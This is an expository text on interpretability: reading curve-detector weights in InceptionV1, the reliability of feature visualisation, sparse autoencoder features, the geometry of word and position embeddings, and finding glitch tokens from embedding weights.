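The layer before, mixed3a, has 256 channels, some of which are smaller and cruder curve detectors. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call these early curve detectors, and the ones in mixed3b full curve detectors. A full curve detector takes input from all 256 channels at 25 positions, so it has 6,400 weights. One can read them in four steps:

1. Find out what the earlier neuron and the later neuron respond to.
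2. Take the 25 weights that connect this one earlier channel to the later neuron, and lay them out as a 5 by 5 grid. Each cell is a position relative to the later neuron's centre.
3. Read the signs. Where a weight is positive, activity in the earlier neuron at that position excites the later neuron. Where it is negative, activity there inhibits it.
4. Check the reading by predicting what a change to the input or the weights will do, and then making the change.

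Suppose the later neuron detects arches and the earlier one detects small arches. The slice between them might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Upper | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Lower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

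If the small-arch detector has an activation of 1 at each of the five positions with large weights, it adds 2.2 to the later neuron's sum. If it has an activation of 1 at each position along the middle row instead, it lowers the sum by 0.3. Raising its activation at the top centre by 0.5 raises the sum by 0.3, regardless of the other 6,399 inputs.

The real slices follow this pattern. Olah and colleagues found that the weights between an early and a full curve detector of the same orientation are strongly positive along the shape of the curve, and zero or slightly negative around it. A small curve that lies along the larger one at any point is therefore evidence for it. If the early detector is slightly tilted from the full one, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two line up better. If the early detector has the opposite orientation (a cup instead of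 an arch), the weights along the arc are negative.

The negative weights would explain why full curve detectors don't respond to curves turned by 180 degrees, even though early ones respond weakly to them. Suppose the early arch detector responds to an arch with 1 and to a cup with 0.2, and the early cup detector does the reverse. With weights of 0.6 and −0.6, an arch contributes 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the full arch detector. A cup contributes 0.12 − 0.6 = −0.48, which the ReLU turns into zero.

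Olah and colleagues also read a car detector several layers later this way. It is excited by window detectors in the upper part of the grid and wheel detectors in the lower part.

### From pixels to curves

The circuit that leads from pixels to the full curve detectors has five stages:

| Layer | Units in the circuit | How the weights build them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor filters | Light and dark bands of weights on the pixels |
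| 2 | Position-tolerant edge detectors | Positive weights from Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs of opposite sign |
| 3 | Short lines and tiny curves | Positive weights from edge detectors arranged end to end |
| 4 (mixed3a) | Lines and early curves | Positive weights from shorter lines and curves along the shape |
| 5 (mixed3b) | Ten full curve detectors | Positive weights from lines and early curves along the arc, negative weights from opposite curves |

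The second layer is a pointwise convolution, so its weights contain no information about position. From the third layer on, shape detectors at every stage have positive weights from simpler detectors that are tangent to their shape. Early curves therefore combine into full curves in much the same way that edges combine into lines.

Olah and colleagues found that the curve detectors connect strongly to later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which is consistent with their name.

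### Rotated copies

If a curve detector is a rotated version of another, its weights are close to a rotated version of the other's weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe many such families in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. In symbols, if T is a rotation that turns neuron a into neuron T(a) and neuron b into T(b), then approximately

weight(a → b) = weight(T(a) → T(b))

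provided that the 5 by 5 grid rotates as well. The weights then depend only on the angle between the two neurons. Ten orientations in each of two layers would give 100 slices, but a reader who knows the rule needs only ten, one for each relative angle. Over the whole curve circuit, this cuts the amount to understand about 50-fold. Olah and colleagues compare it to reverse-engineering a program and finding that the same function appears many times in the code.

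Other kinds of transformation similarly reduce the work of reading weights. Some detectors come in a range of hues, and each is excited by the detector of the same hue in the previous layer and inhibited by those of slightly different hues. Line detectors are excited by a change of colour across the line and inhibited by a change along it, whatever the colours. In the middle layers, rotated families become less common and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, become more common.

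The copies are not exact, however. Some families are missing a rotated neuron, and one member may have a connection that the others lack. A reader who studies one neuron and assumes the rest are the same would miss these differences. The clearest published example shows four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, which Olah and colleagues say they picked for their clean weights and even spacing.

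They also tested the idea by training a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. If the families in InceptionV1 were real, this network should learn similar ones. The prediction could have failed, but the network did learn curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur. However, they compared the features by eye, and the network classified images very poorly because nobody had tuned it.

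### Evidence that the neurons detect curves

Every reading above depends on having named the neurons correctly. Researchers examined one of the ten, channel 379 of mixed3b (3b:379), in particular detail.

The researchers began with feature visualisation, which always produced images of curves for the curve neurons, even when they rewarded variety among the images. Because the procedure adjusts an image and keeps only changes that raise the activation, it shows that curves cause the neuron to fire. It doesn't show how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs, most of which activate it weakly or not at all.

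On ImageNet, neuron 3b:379 is active at only about 11% of image positions, and strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones. One of the researchers therefore took equal numbers of images from each range of activation and, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded, sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves, which are more than 45 degrees from the neuron's orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation. The highest activations came from curves at the right orientation, weak activations tended to come from flat or slightly misaligned curves, and opposing curves gave the most negative sums before the ReLU.

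Equal sampling makes strong activations look more common than they are. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each range of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. The researchers attribute much of the remainder to faint curves that the labeller missed, and to noise. As evidence, they show pictures of which earlier neurons contributed to the response, many of them containing subtle curves. But the pictures show each earlier neuron as its feature visualisation, so an early curve detector that fired on something other than a curve would still appear as a curve.

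Drawn curves need no labelling and get around the rarity of curves in photographs. The researchers rendered curves at many orientations and radii and recorded the activation for each. The best ones raised the activation of curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii but only a narrow range of orientations, and colour or filling made little difference. They responded partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, and to angles when one arm lay along the tangent of the preferred curve. As the researchers rounded an angle into an arc, the response grew stronger. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

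In a fourth test, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve detector. As the photographs turned, that detector's response fell along a bell-shaped curve, and the detector for the next orientation began to respond. Plotting responses against angle on a circle gives a radial tuning curve, which makes any missing orientation easy to see. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the same kind of plot to curve-detecting features in vision transformers.

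Such tests matter because a plausible name can be wrong. A neuron in the next layer, mixed4a, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans from above, so it is better described as a detector for tilted circles. Someone who called it a curve detector would misread its connections to neurons for household objects.

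### Can feature visualisation be trusted?

Weight diagrams often label the neurons at both ends with feature visualisations, so an unreliable visualisation would undermine the whole diagram. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-part argument against relying on feature visualisations.

They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. In one case, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during feature visualisation. For photographs, it lets through the signal from a feather detector and blocks the signal from a donut detector. For artificial images, it does the opposite. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. When they scrambled the visualisations of InceptionV1's entire last layer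 in this way, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network, ResNet-50, look nearly identical without affecting accuracy.

The second part is more relevant to InceptionV1's curve detectors because nobody tampered with them. Geirhos and colleagues generated visualisations for the classes in the last layer of the ordinary InceptionV1 and compared how the network processed these with how it processed photographs of the same classes. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, a visualisation shared about as few active units with photographs of its class as photographs of a different class did. The network processes the visualisation in an unusual way to reach the right output, so the visualisation explains little about how photographs produce that output.

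This result doesn't directly apply to curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues chose the last layer because its units have a known correct meaning, and they did not test visualisations made for early neurons. A curve detector is only five layers from the pixels, so a visualisation has less room to reach it by an unusual route, but we would have to run the same comparison on it to be sure.

The third part is a mathematical limit. Feature visualisation finds an input that maximises a function, and knowing where a function is highest and lowest generally says little about its values elsewhere. The problem arises even with two pixels and no hidden layer. Consider

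f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

where each pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1. Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But for an image with only the first pixel lit, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for much broader classes of function, including neural networks. In this small example, reading the two weights settles at once what the visualisation leaves open.

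Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, and combining it with other evidence such as natural images. They warn, however, that an adversary can manipulate the choice of natural images too. The work on curve detectors largely meets this standard. For instance, the test with drawn curves measures the neuron's response to hundreds of inputs without optimisation, so none of the three objections applies to it. Olah and colleagues list seven lines of evidence that agree with each other. These are not completely independent, because three of them use the circuit's weights, whose interpretation depends on the names given to earlier neurons. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence can't rule out a rare secondary stimulus that nobody thought to try.

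### Setting the weights by hand

Someone who understands how a circuit works should be able to build another one. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for the curve detectors in *Curve Circuits*. They built a network of about 50,000 parameters and set its weights using the rules described above, without training it or copying InceptionV1's values. Gabor filters feed line detectors, which feed early curve detectors, which feed full curve detectors, with excitation along each tangent.

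On drawn curves, the artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a diagram of selected weights, which can look convincing even if it omits something essential, because a network built from incomplete rules would fail to detect curves. The test also covers a whole chain of layers, in which errors at one stage would carry over to the next.

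The hand-written detectors were less robust than the originals to differences in colour and texture. Drawn curves on a plain background are the easiest case for them because nothing else in the image interferes. The rules therefore explain how the network can detect a curve's shape, but not fully how it finds one in a photograph of fur or foliage. The many weaker connections from colour and texture neurons, which the basic account leaves out, may be part of the explanation.

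Rebuilding a circuit also can't prove that the original works only in the way the rules describe. Showing this requires changing the original circuit. Olah and colleagues argue that such changes make claims about circuits falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

### Where multiplied weights mislead

The 5 by 5 slices are virtual weights, which are not stored in InceptionV1's file. They skip a narrow bottleneck layer whose 32 channels are often polysemantic. *Visualizing Weights* calls them expanded weights and computes them as gradients after replacing each nonlinear step with the closest linear one.

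Expanded weights can be misleading because they ignore the bottleneck's ReLU. Suppose a bottleneck unit receives input from curve detector A with weight 1 and from curve detector B with weight −1, and connects to a later neuron with weight 2. The expanded weights are 2 for A and −2 for B. When only A is active, with an activation of 1, the later neuron receives 2, as expected. When only B is active, with the same activation, the bottleneck's sum is −1, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the later neuron receives 0 instead of −2. So B can cancel excitation from A but can't inhibit the later neuron by itself, which can't be seen from the expanded weight alone.

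Multiplying weights across more layers sometimes makes a circuit clearer. One neuron in mixed3b responds to black and white in the centre of its field and colour around it. Its strongest inputs are five neurons that compare black and white with colour, and their combined effect is hard to see. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that the five neurons together respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

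For boundary detectors, the same procedure gives a badly wrong answer. These neurons respond where fine texture meets a smooth area, regardless of which side the texture is on. They combine two kinds of earlier detector, one for texture on the right and one for texture on the left. Let R and L be the amounts of texture on each side. A simplified boundary detector computes

ReLU(R − L) + ReLU(L − R)

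Texture on the right raises the output from 0 to 1 if the left is smooth, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the left is textured. Expanding the weights without the ReLUs hides this effect, because the two terms cancel and every expanded weight is zero. *Visualizing Weights* reports this kind of cancellation for a boundary detector in mixed3b. A texture neuron two layers back strongly affects the intermediate detectors, but its expanded weights to the boundary detector are almost zero.

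One can detect the problem by searching for the largest gradient that any input produces between the two neurons, or by computing the gradient separately for many images and grouping the results. But unlike a weight, these measurements describe the connection only in particular contexts.

### The long tail of small weights

The account of the curve circuit is based on the largest of each detector's 6,400 expanded weights. Olah and colleagues report no sign of a second cause of firing, but they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. Even if each of these is negligible alone, thousands of them can shift a detector's summed input substantially when many of the input neurons are active at once.

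*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a method that removes whole slices of weights from a convolutional network while trying to preserve the activations of one chosen feature. A sparse set of paths was enough to approximate the feature well, so a short account of a circuit need not leave out much. Criteria that estimate how much each connection matters to the feature were better at finding those paths than removing the smallest weights first.

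Sorting slices by size is convenient, but a weight's effect also depends on how active its input neuron is. A reader who sorts this way may therefore spend time on connections with little effect and miss some with more.

### Curve detectors missing from the neurons

The radial tuning curves of the ten detectors have two large gaps, at orientations that none of them covers well. InceptionV1 also has "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations, and these partly explain the gaps. It remained unclear whether the network lacks proper detectors for the missing orientations or represents them in a way that inspecting individual neurons would not reveal.

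Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found evidence for the second possibility using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to approximate each activation vector x of a layer as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, a particular combination of neurons, and each f is how strongly that feature is active on the current input. A penalty keeps most f values at zero. There can be more directions than neurons, and Gorton allowed eight times as many in mixed3b. Some of the resulting features closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations in several of the gaps, where no single neuron responded.

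A double curve neuron split mainly into three features, one for each of its two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error. When she increased the penalty, this feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents the results as examples from an early study, not a systematic survey.

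If a feature is a direction across several neurons, no single stored weight describes its connections. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a rule from *Zoom In* that gives the weight between two features as n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where n₁ and n₂ are the directions of the earlier and later features and W is the weight matrix between their layers. For example, if an earlier feature consists of 0.6 of one neuron and 0.8 of another, and these neurons connect to a later neuron with weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the feature's weight to that neuron is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Both stored weights are large, but their contributions cancel, so the feature has no direct effect on the later neuron.

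With this rule, researchers can trace circuits between features much as they did between neurons. The same 2025 work traces one such circuit through several later layers. Features for animals facing left and animals facing right both feed into a feature for animal faces, which feeds into features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs.

More recent work gives reason to doubt that networks represent curves with a list of separate detectors. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) modified the sparse autoencoder so that a feature can occupy a block of several dimensions instead of a single direction. One block was active for curves of every orientation. As they rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They described the loop as a sum of waves, and the first three accounted for 89% of its variation: 59% for the wave that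 repeats once per full turn, 18% for the one that repeats twice and 12% for the one that repeats three times.

On this view, each curve neuron covers a segment of a continuous loop, and Gorton's features cover smaller segments. Fel and colleagues studied activations, not weights, and their result does not undermine the readings of the neurons' connections. A positive weight from an early arch detector still excites the full arch detector. But the number of curve detectors, and therefore the number of connections to read, depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the loop.

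## Reading token and position embeddings

Researchers had to run several kinds of test to establish what InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to. The rows of a language model's embedding table need no such tests, because each row belongs to one token listed in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The columns are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes the architecture leaves arbitrary. Each weight therefore links a known token to a coordinate whose meaning is unknown. The table in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. The number in column 212 of the row for "cat" usually means nothing by itself, but one can compare the whole row with other rows.

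### What a rotation leaves unchanged

Here are three made-up embeddings with two columns each, before and after the 53-degree rotation used earlier for hidden units.

| Token | Original row | Row after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| dog | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| Tuesday | (3, −4) | (5, 0) |

The rotation changes all six entries. In the original first column, "dog" and "Tuesday" have the same value, so a reader might look for a shared property. After the rotation, their values in that column are the furthest apart. As with the hidden units, both tables could belong to the same model.

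The rotation doesn't change the rows' lengths, the distances between them, or the angles between them. The angle is usually measured by its cosine, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two rows' lengths. All three rows have length 5, so the cosine between "cat" and "dog" is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/25 = 0.96 in the original table. After the rotation it is (0 × −1.4 + 5 × 4.8)/25, which is also 0.96. In both tables, the cosine is 0 between "cat" and "Tuesday" and −0.28 between "dog" and "Tuesday".

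### How to compare rows

To test whether an embedding table represents the order of the months, a researcher should choose the tokens by meaning, before looking at the geometry, and watch for words such as "May" that have another use.

The next step is to centre the rows by subtracting their average from each. Rows often share a large common part, which makes every pair look similar. For example, adding 10 to the first entry of all three original rows above would raise the cosine between "cat" and "Tuesday" from 0 to 0.87, although the difference between their rows would stay the same. Centring removes the common part, but it also lowers cosines when there are few tokens. If the centred rows have equal lengths, the average cosine between different rows is exactly −1/(n − 1) for n tokens, which is −0.5 for three tokens and −0.09 for twelve.

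One can then compute the cosine for every pair, or plot the rows along their first two or three principal components.

A pattern in the plot needs two comparisons. Randomly reassigning the token labels among the rows shows how often the pattern would match the meanings by chance. Twelve points on a ring can have about 20 million orders, ignoring direction and starting point, so the months would almost never fall into calendar order by chance. Four points have only three orders, so the seasons would fall into the correct order one time in three. Running the same analysis on an untrained table shows what the method produces from random numbers. Two random rows with 768 entries typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, but principal components will still find directions of greatest variation in a random table.

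### Why the geometry follows from word statistics

The positions of the rows largely reflect which words appear near which others. Researchers understand this best for word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one vector w for each word and another vector c for the same word as a neighbour. It trains on pairs of words that occurred close together in real text, plus k random pairs for each real one. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(w · c), where σ is the sigmoid function.

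Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out the best dot product for each pair. If a pair occurs n times, and would occur e times if words were scattered at random, it contributes

n · log σ(w · c) + k · e · log σ(−w · c)

to the quantity that training maximises. The real pairs push the dot product up and the random pairs push it down. They balance when

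w · c = log(n/e) − log k

The term log(n/e) is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. Suppose a text contains a million pairs, with "snow" in 1,000 of them and "winter" as the neighbour in 2,000. We would expect them to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 40 times, their PMI is log 20, or about 3.0, and with k = 5 their dot product should be about 1.4.

Words with similar neighbours therefore get similar vectors. If "cat" and "dog" had the same PMI with every neighbour, their vectors would need the same dot product with every neighbour's vector c. If the c vectors span the whole space, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" must then be identical.

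The formula holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair independently. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, and even with 1,000 dimensions word2vec ended 6 to 7% away from the best possible value of its objective. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what a smaller table keeps. They simplified word2vec's loss and used one table for both roles. Under certain settings, this model tries to reproduce a matrix with the entries

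Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the words. The entry is zero for unrelated words and behaves much like PMI, but it can't go beyond −2 or 2. A table with d columns learns the d strongest perpendicular patterns in this matrix, its top eigenvectors, roughly one at a time.

On a standard analogy test, the simplified model got 65.1% right and word2vec got 68.0%. Compressing the PMI matrix directly to the same 200 dimensions gave only 8.4%. So although PMI is the right target for an embedding table of unlimited size, it is a poor guide to what a table of limited size will contain.

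The strongest patterns are easy to name. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the words closest to the top component are people's names, followed by words about government and then geography. By the hundredth component, the closest words for word2vec include "il", "northern", "worker" and "laid", which have no obvious theme. Even the readable components don't line up with the table's stored columns. The loss depends only on dot products between rows, so training leaves the components at an arbitrary rotation set by the random starting weights.

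The statistics also explain why some analogies work by addition, as in "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) models words as combinations of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female. If each attribute separately multiplies the chance of seeing a given neighbouring word, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Changing "male" to "female" then adds the same vector whether or not the word is royal.

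### Months in a circle

The embeddings of some sets of words form recognisable shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces these shapes to a symmetry in text. For example, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them rather than on which months they are.

Four seasons are enough to see why this matters. Suppose the rows must have a dot product of 1 with themselves, 0 with neighbouring seasons and −1 with the opposite season. The rows

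winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0), autumn (0, −1)

satisfy this, and they are the corners of a square in calendar order. In two dimensions, every other solution is a rotation or reflection of this one. For twelve months, the theory gives a cosine and a sine wave with one cycle per year, which trace a circle, plus weaker waves with two or more cycles. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia closely match these predictions.

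Karkada and colleagues then removed every month–month entry from the co-occurrence matrix. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order in a 1,000-dimensional embedding. Their co-occurrences with other words contain the same information, since "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. A reader therefore can't attribute the angle between two words' rows to the sentences in which those words appear together.

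The same shapes occur inside large language models, but that comparison used internal activations, which depend on context and so are weaker evidence about the stored embedding table. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the theory from word2vec to models that predict the next token, and again finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics. Neither result shows that later layers use a given shape. Showing that would require changing the table's rows and measuring the effect on the output.

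### Searching for readable columns

Since the stored columns are an arbitrary mixture, one can look for a rotation that unmixes them. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, used independent component analysis (ICA). They centred the table and rescaled its principal components so that the columns had equal variance and were uncorrelated. Any further rotation preserves these properties, so ICA chooses one using the shape of each column's distribution. Mixtures of independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so ICA looks for the rotation that makes the columns' distributions least bell-shaped.

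In 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings, many of the new columns had a clear theme. The row for "ferrari" had large values in a column headed by words for cars and in another headed by "italian". The row for "kurosawa" had large values in the columns for film and "japanese".

To measure this, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five words with the highest values in each column, added an unrelated word, and scored how clearly the unrelated word stood out in the embedding space. ICA scored 1.57, varimax (an older rotation method) 1.26, and principal components 1.13. ZCA, which equalises the variances while changing the original columns as little as possible, scored 1.04.

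The results across languages matter more, because a tidy basis is not necessarily meaningful. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on English and five other languages, then paired columns that had similar values for translated words. After this pairing, the nearest foreign word to an English word was the correct translation 19.5% of the time on average, against 0.9% for principal components. When they randomly rotated and rescaled each language's table before the analysis, ICA's accuracy barely changed, at 18.6%. The accuracy of a method that had learned from translation pairs how to rotate one language onto another fell from 85.0% to 18.7%. ICA must therefore be finding axes in the arrangement of the rows themselves, regardless of the coordinates used to store them.

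ICA can find at most as many components as the table has columns, so a 300-column table yields at most 300, and language surely has more themes than that. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) notes that the components are only approximately independent. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) reports over 100 axes that match across models including BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, again in activations computed from text.

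### Tokens that training missed

All these patterns describe the language as much as the model. Embedding tables also contain information specific to the model, such as which tokens rarely appeared in its training text. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a separate sample of text. If that sample contains a string that is rare in the model's training text, the string can get an embedding row that barely changes during training. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which came from a Reddit username. Such "glitch tokens" can cause a model to produce garbled or irrelevant text.

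*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used the weights to find these tokens. Most of the models it tested have separate input and output embedding tables. In those models, an input row receives a training signal only when its token appears in the text. Many training setups also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplies a row by 0.9999, a row with no other updates shrinks to about 0.005% of its original length after 100,000 steps. A very short input row therefore suggests an unused token.

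Output rows behave differently because the model scores every token at every step. Training keeps lowering the scores of tokens that are never the right answer, which pushes their rows in a similar direction. For models that use one table for both input and output ("tied" embeddings), Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and measured each row's cosine with that average. Rotation doesn't change lengths or cosines, so both methods work without knowing what any column means.

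They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens and counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 | 0.03% |
| GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
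| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The differences between models fit this explanation. Pythia's developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same text. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL.

OLMo v1.7 allowed a more direct check because its developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in training. The weight measures tracked these counts all the way from unseen tokens to the most common. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompting test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191. The shortlist drawn from the weights included 175 of these (92%) while covering only 2% of the vocabulary.

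### When the same signal means something else

A short row indicates an unused token only under some training setups. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so its unused input rows never shrank. In Pythia, weight decay affects only the rows in use at each step, so unused rows stay well above zero. In GPT-2, the pattern is reversed. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the longest rows belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens. GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so training also constantly adjusts unused rows to make their tokens less likely to be predicted, which may explain their length.

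Anyone training a new model can reduce this uncertainty by adding vocabulary tokens that they know will never occur in the training data. *MUTANT* (2025) describes doing this in models with the Llama-3.2-1B design. The average of the added tokens' embedding rows gave a reference direction, and the tokens whose rows were closest to it were the likely glitch tokens.

Undertrained rows may also have led to a wrong conclusion in a recent reading of whole tables. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied the singular value decomposition to the output tables of three open-weight models, without running the models. Some components had clear themes, such as one in GPT-OSS-120B that grouped software terms like "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors". A related score picked out a known Chinese glitch token. In Gemma-2-2B, the tightest cluster consisted of words spelled with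 the long s (ſ) of old printed books, and Miyashita concluded that Gemma's training text included many digitised historical documents.

It is at least as plausible that the cluster formed because old books were in the tokenizer's sample but largely missing from the model's training text. Land and Bartolo had found many long-s tokens among the *under-trained* ones in the first Gemma models, whose vocabulary is the same size. Unused output rows point in a similar direction, so they would also form a tight cluster. Miyashita did not centre the table, which lets a direction shared by many rows dominate the first component. Comparing the long-s rows with known unused ones, and prompting the model to repeat the words, would help to decide between the two explanations.

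Glitch tokens remain common in current models, though the numbers depend heavily on the test. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. The test flagged 17.17% of the vocabulary in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B. These figures can't be compared with Land and Bartolo's, because a model can fail to count the letters in a token that it has seen millions of times.

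Tang and colleagues tried to repair each glitch token by replacing it with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. When asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, one model described a fort-building game, but after the substitution it correctly described an icon library. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of glitch tokens without changing any weights. In those cases the rest of the network could handle the text, and the failure came from representing it with a single embedding row. Some of the gain may come from shorter pieces being easier to spell and count.

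### The helix in GPT-2's position embeddings

GPT-2 has another table in which we know what each row represents, with one row for each position from the first to the 1,024th. Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so GPT-2 adds the learned vector for a token's position to the token's embedding. These vectors were random at the start of training, and nothing in the setup specified that position 5 comes between 4 and 6.

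*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* shows that the learned position vectors, plotted along their three main principal components, lie in order along a spiral shaped like a coiled spring. On a perfect helix, the distance between two points depends only on how many steps separate them. This resembles the symmetry behind the circle of months, and would suit a model that uses the distance between words. The post leaves open why GPT-2 learned this shape, and other models do not always learn it. Among the OPT models, which also learn their position vectors, the 350-million-parameter version has a similar periodic pattern, but the smallest and the larger ones do not.

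The position vectors lie in a small set of directions roughly perpendicular to the token embeddings, so later layers can separate a token's position from its identity. Gibson (2025) found that the position vectors' lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. He suggests that stable lengths help the model handle layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream at the start of each layer.

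The helix alone does not show how GPT-2 uses its position embeddings. Some of the model's attention heads attend to the previous token, and they could do so by turning one step back along the helix. If they did, averaging neighbouring rows of the position table in groups should disable them, but experiments of this kind on GPT-2 small suggest that it does not find the previous token this way. Current models no longer add position vectors to the embeddings, so they have no such table to read.

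### A language model with no layers

Reading single entries becomes possible when both ends of a weight are tokens. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with all its layers removed. It looks up the current token's embedding and immediately converts it to scores with the unembedding. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix, the whole model is their product:

T = W_U W_E

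T has a row for every possible next token and a column for every current token. Suppose the embedding of "Barack" is (2, 1), and the unembeddings of "Obama" and "the" are (3, 0) and (0, 2). In the "Barack" column, the entries for "Obama" and "the" are then 6 and 2. The model turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so "Obama" is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as "the". Like the product W₂W₁ earlier, T stays the same under any rotation.

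The model's only input is the current token, so its best possible predictions match how often each token follows that one in the training text. Training therefore drives T towards the logarithms of these frequencies, called bigram probabilities. As with the digit classifier, only differences between scores for the same input matter. Anyone can check an entry by counting token pairs in the training text. The match can't be perfect, because a model with GPT-2's dimensions would have to represent 2.5 billion entries with about 77 million weights.

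In a model with layers, the same product describes the direct path, on which a token's embedding travels down the residual stream to the output without any layer changing it. But the final score is the sum of this path's contribution and everything the layers add, and training fits only the total. If the layers already account for part of a bigram statistic, the direct path needs to supply only the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often helps with pairs that general rules of grammar don't cover, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

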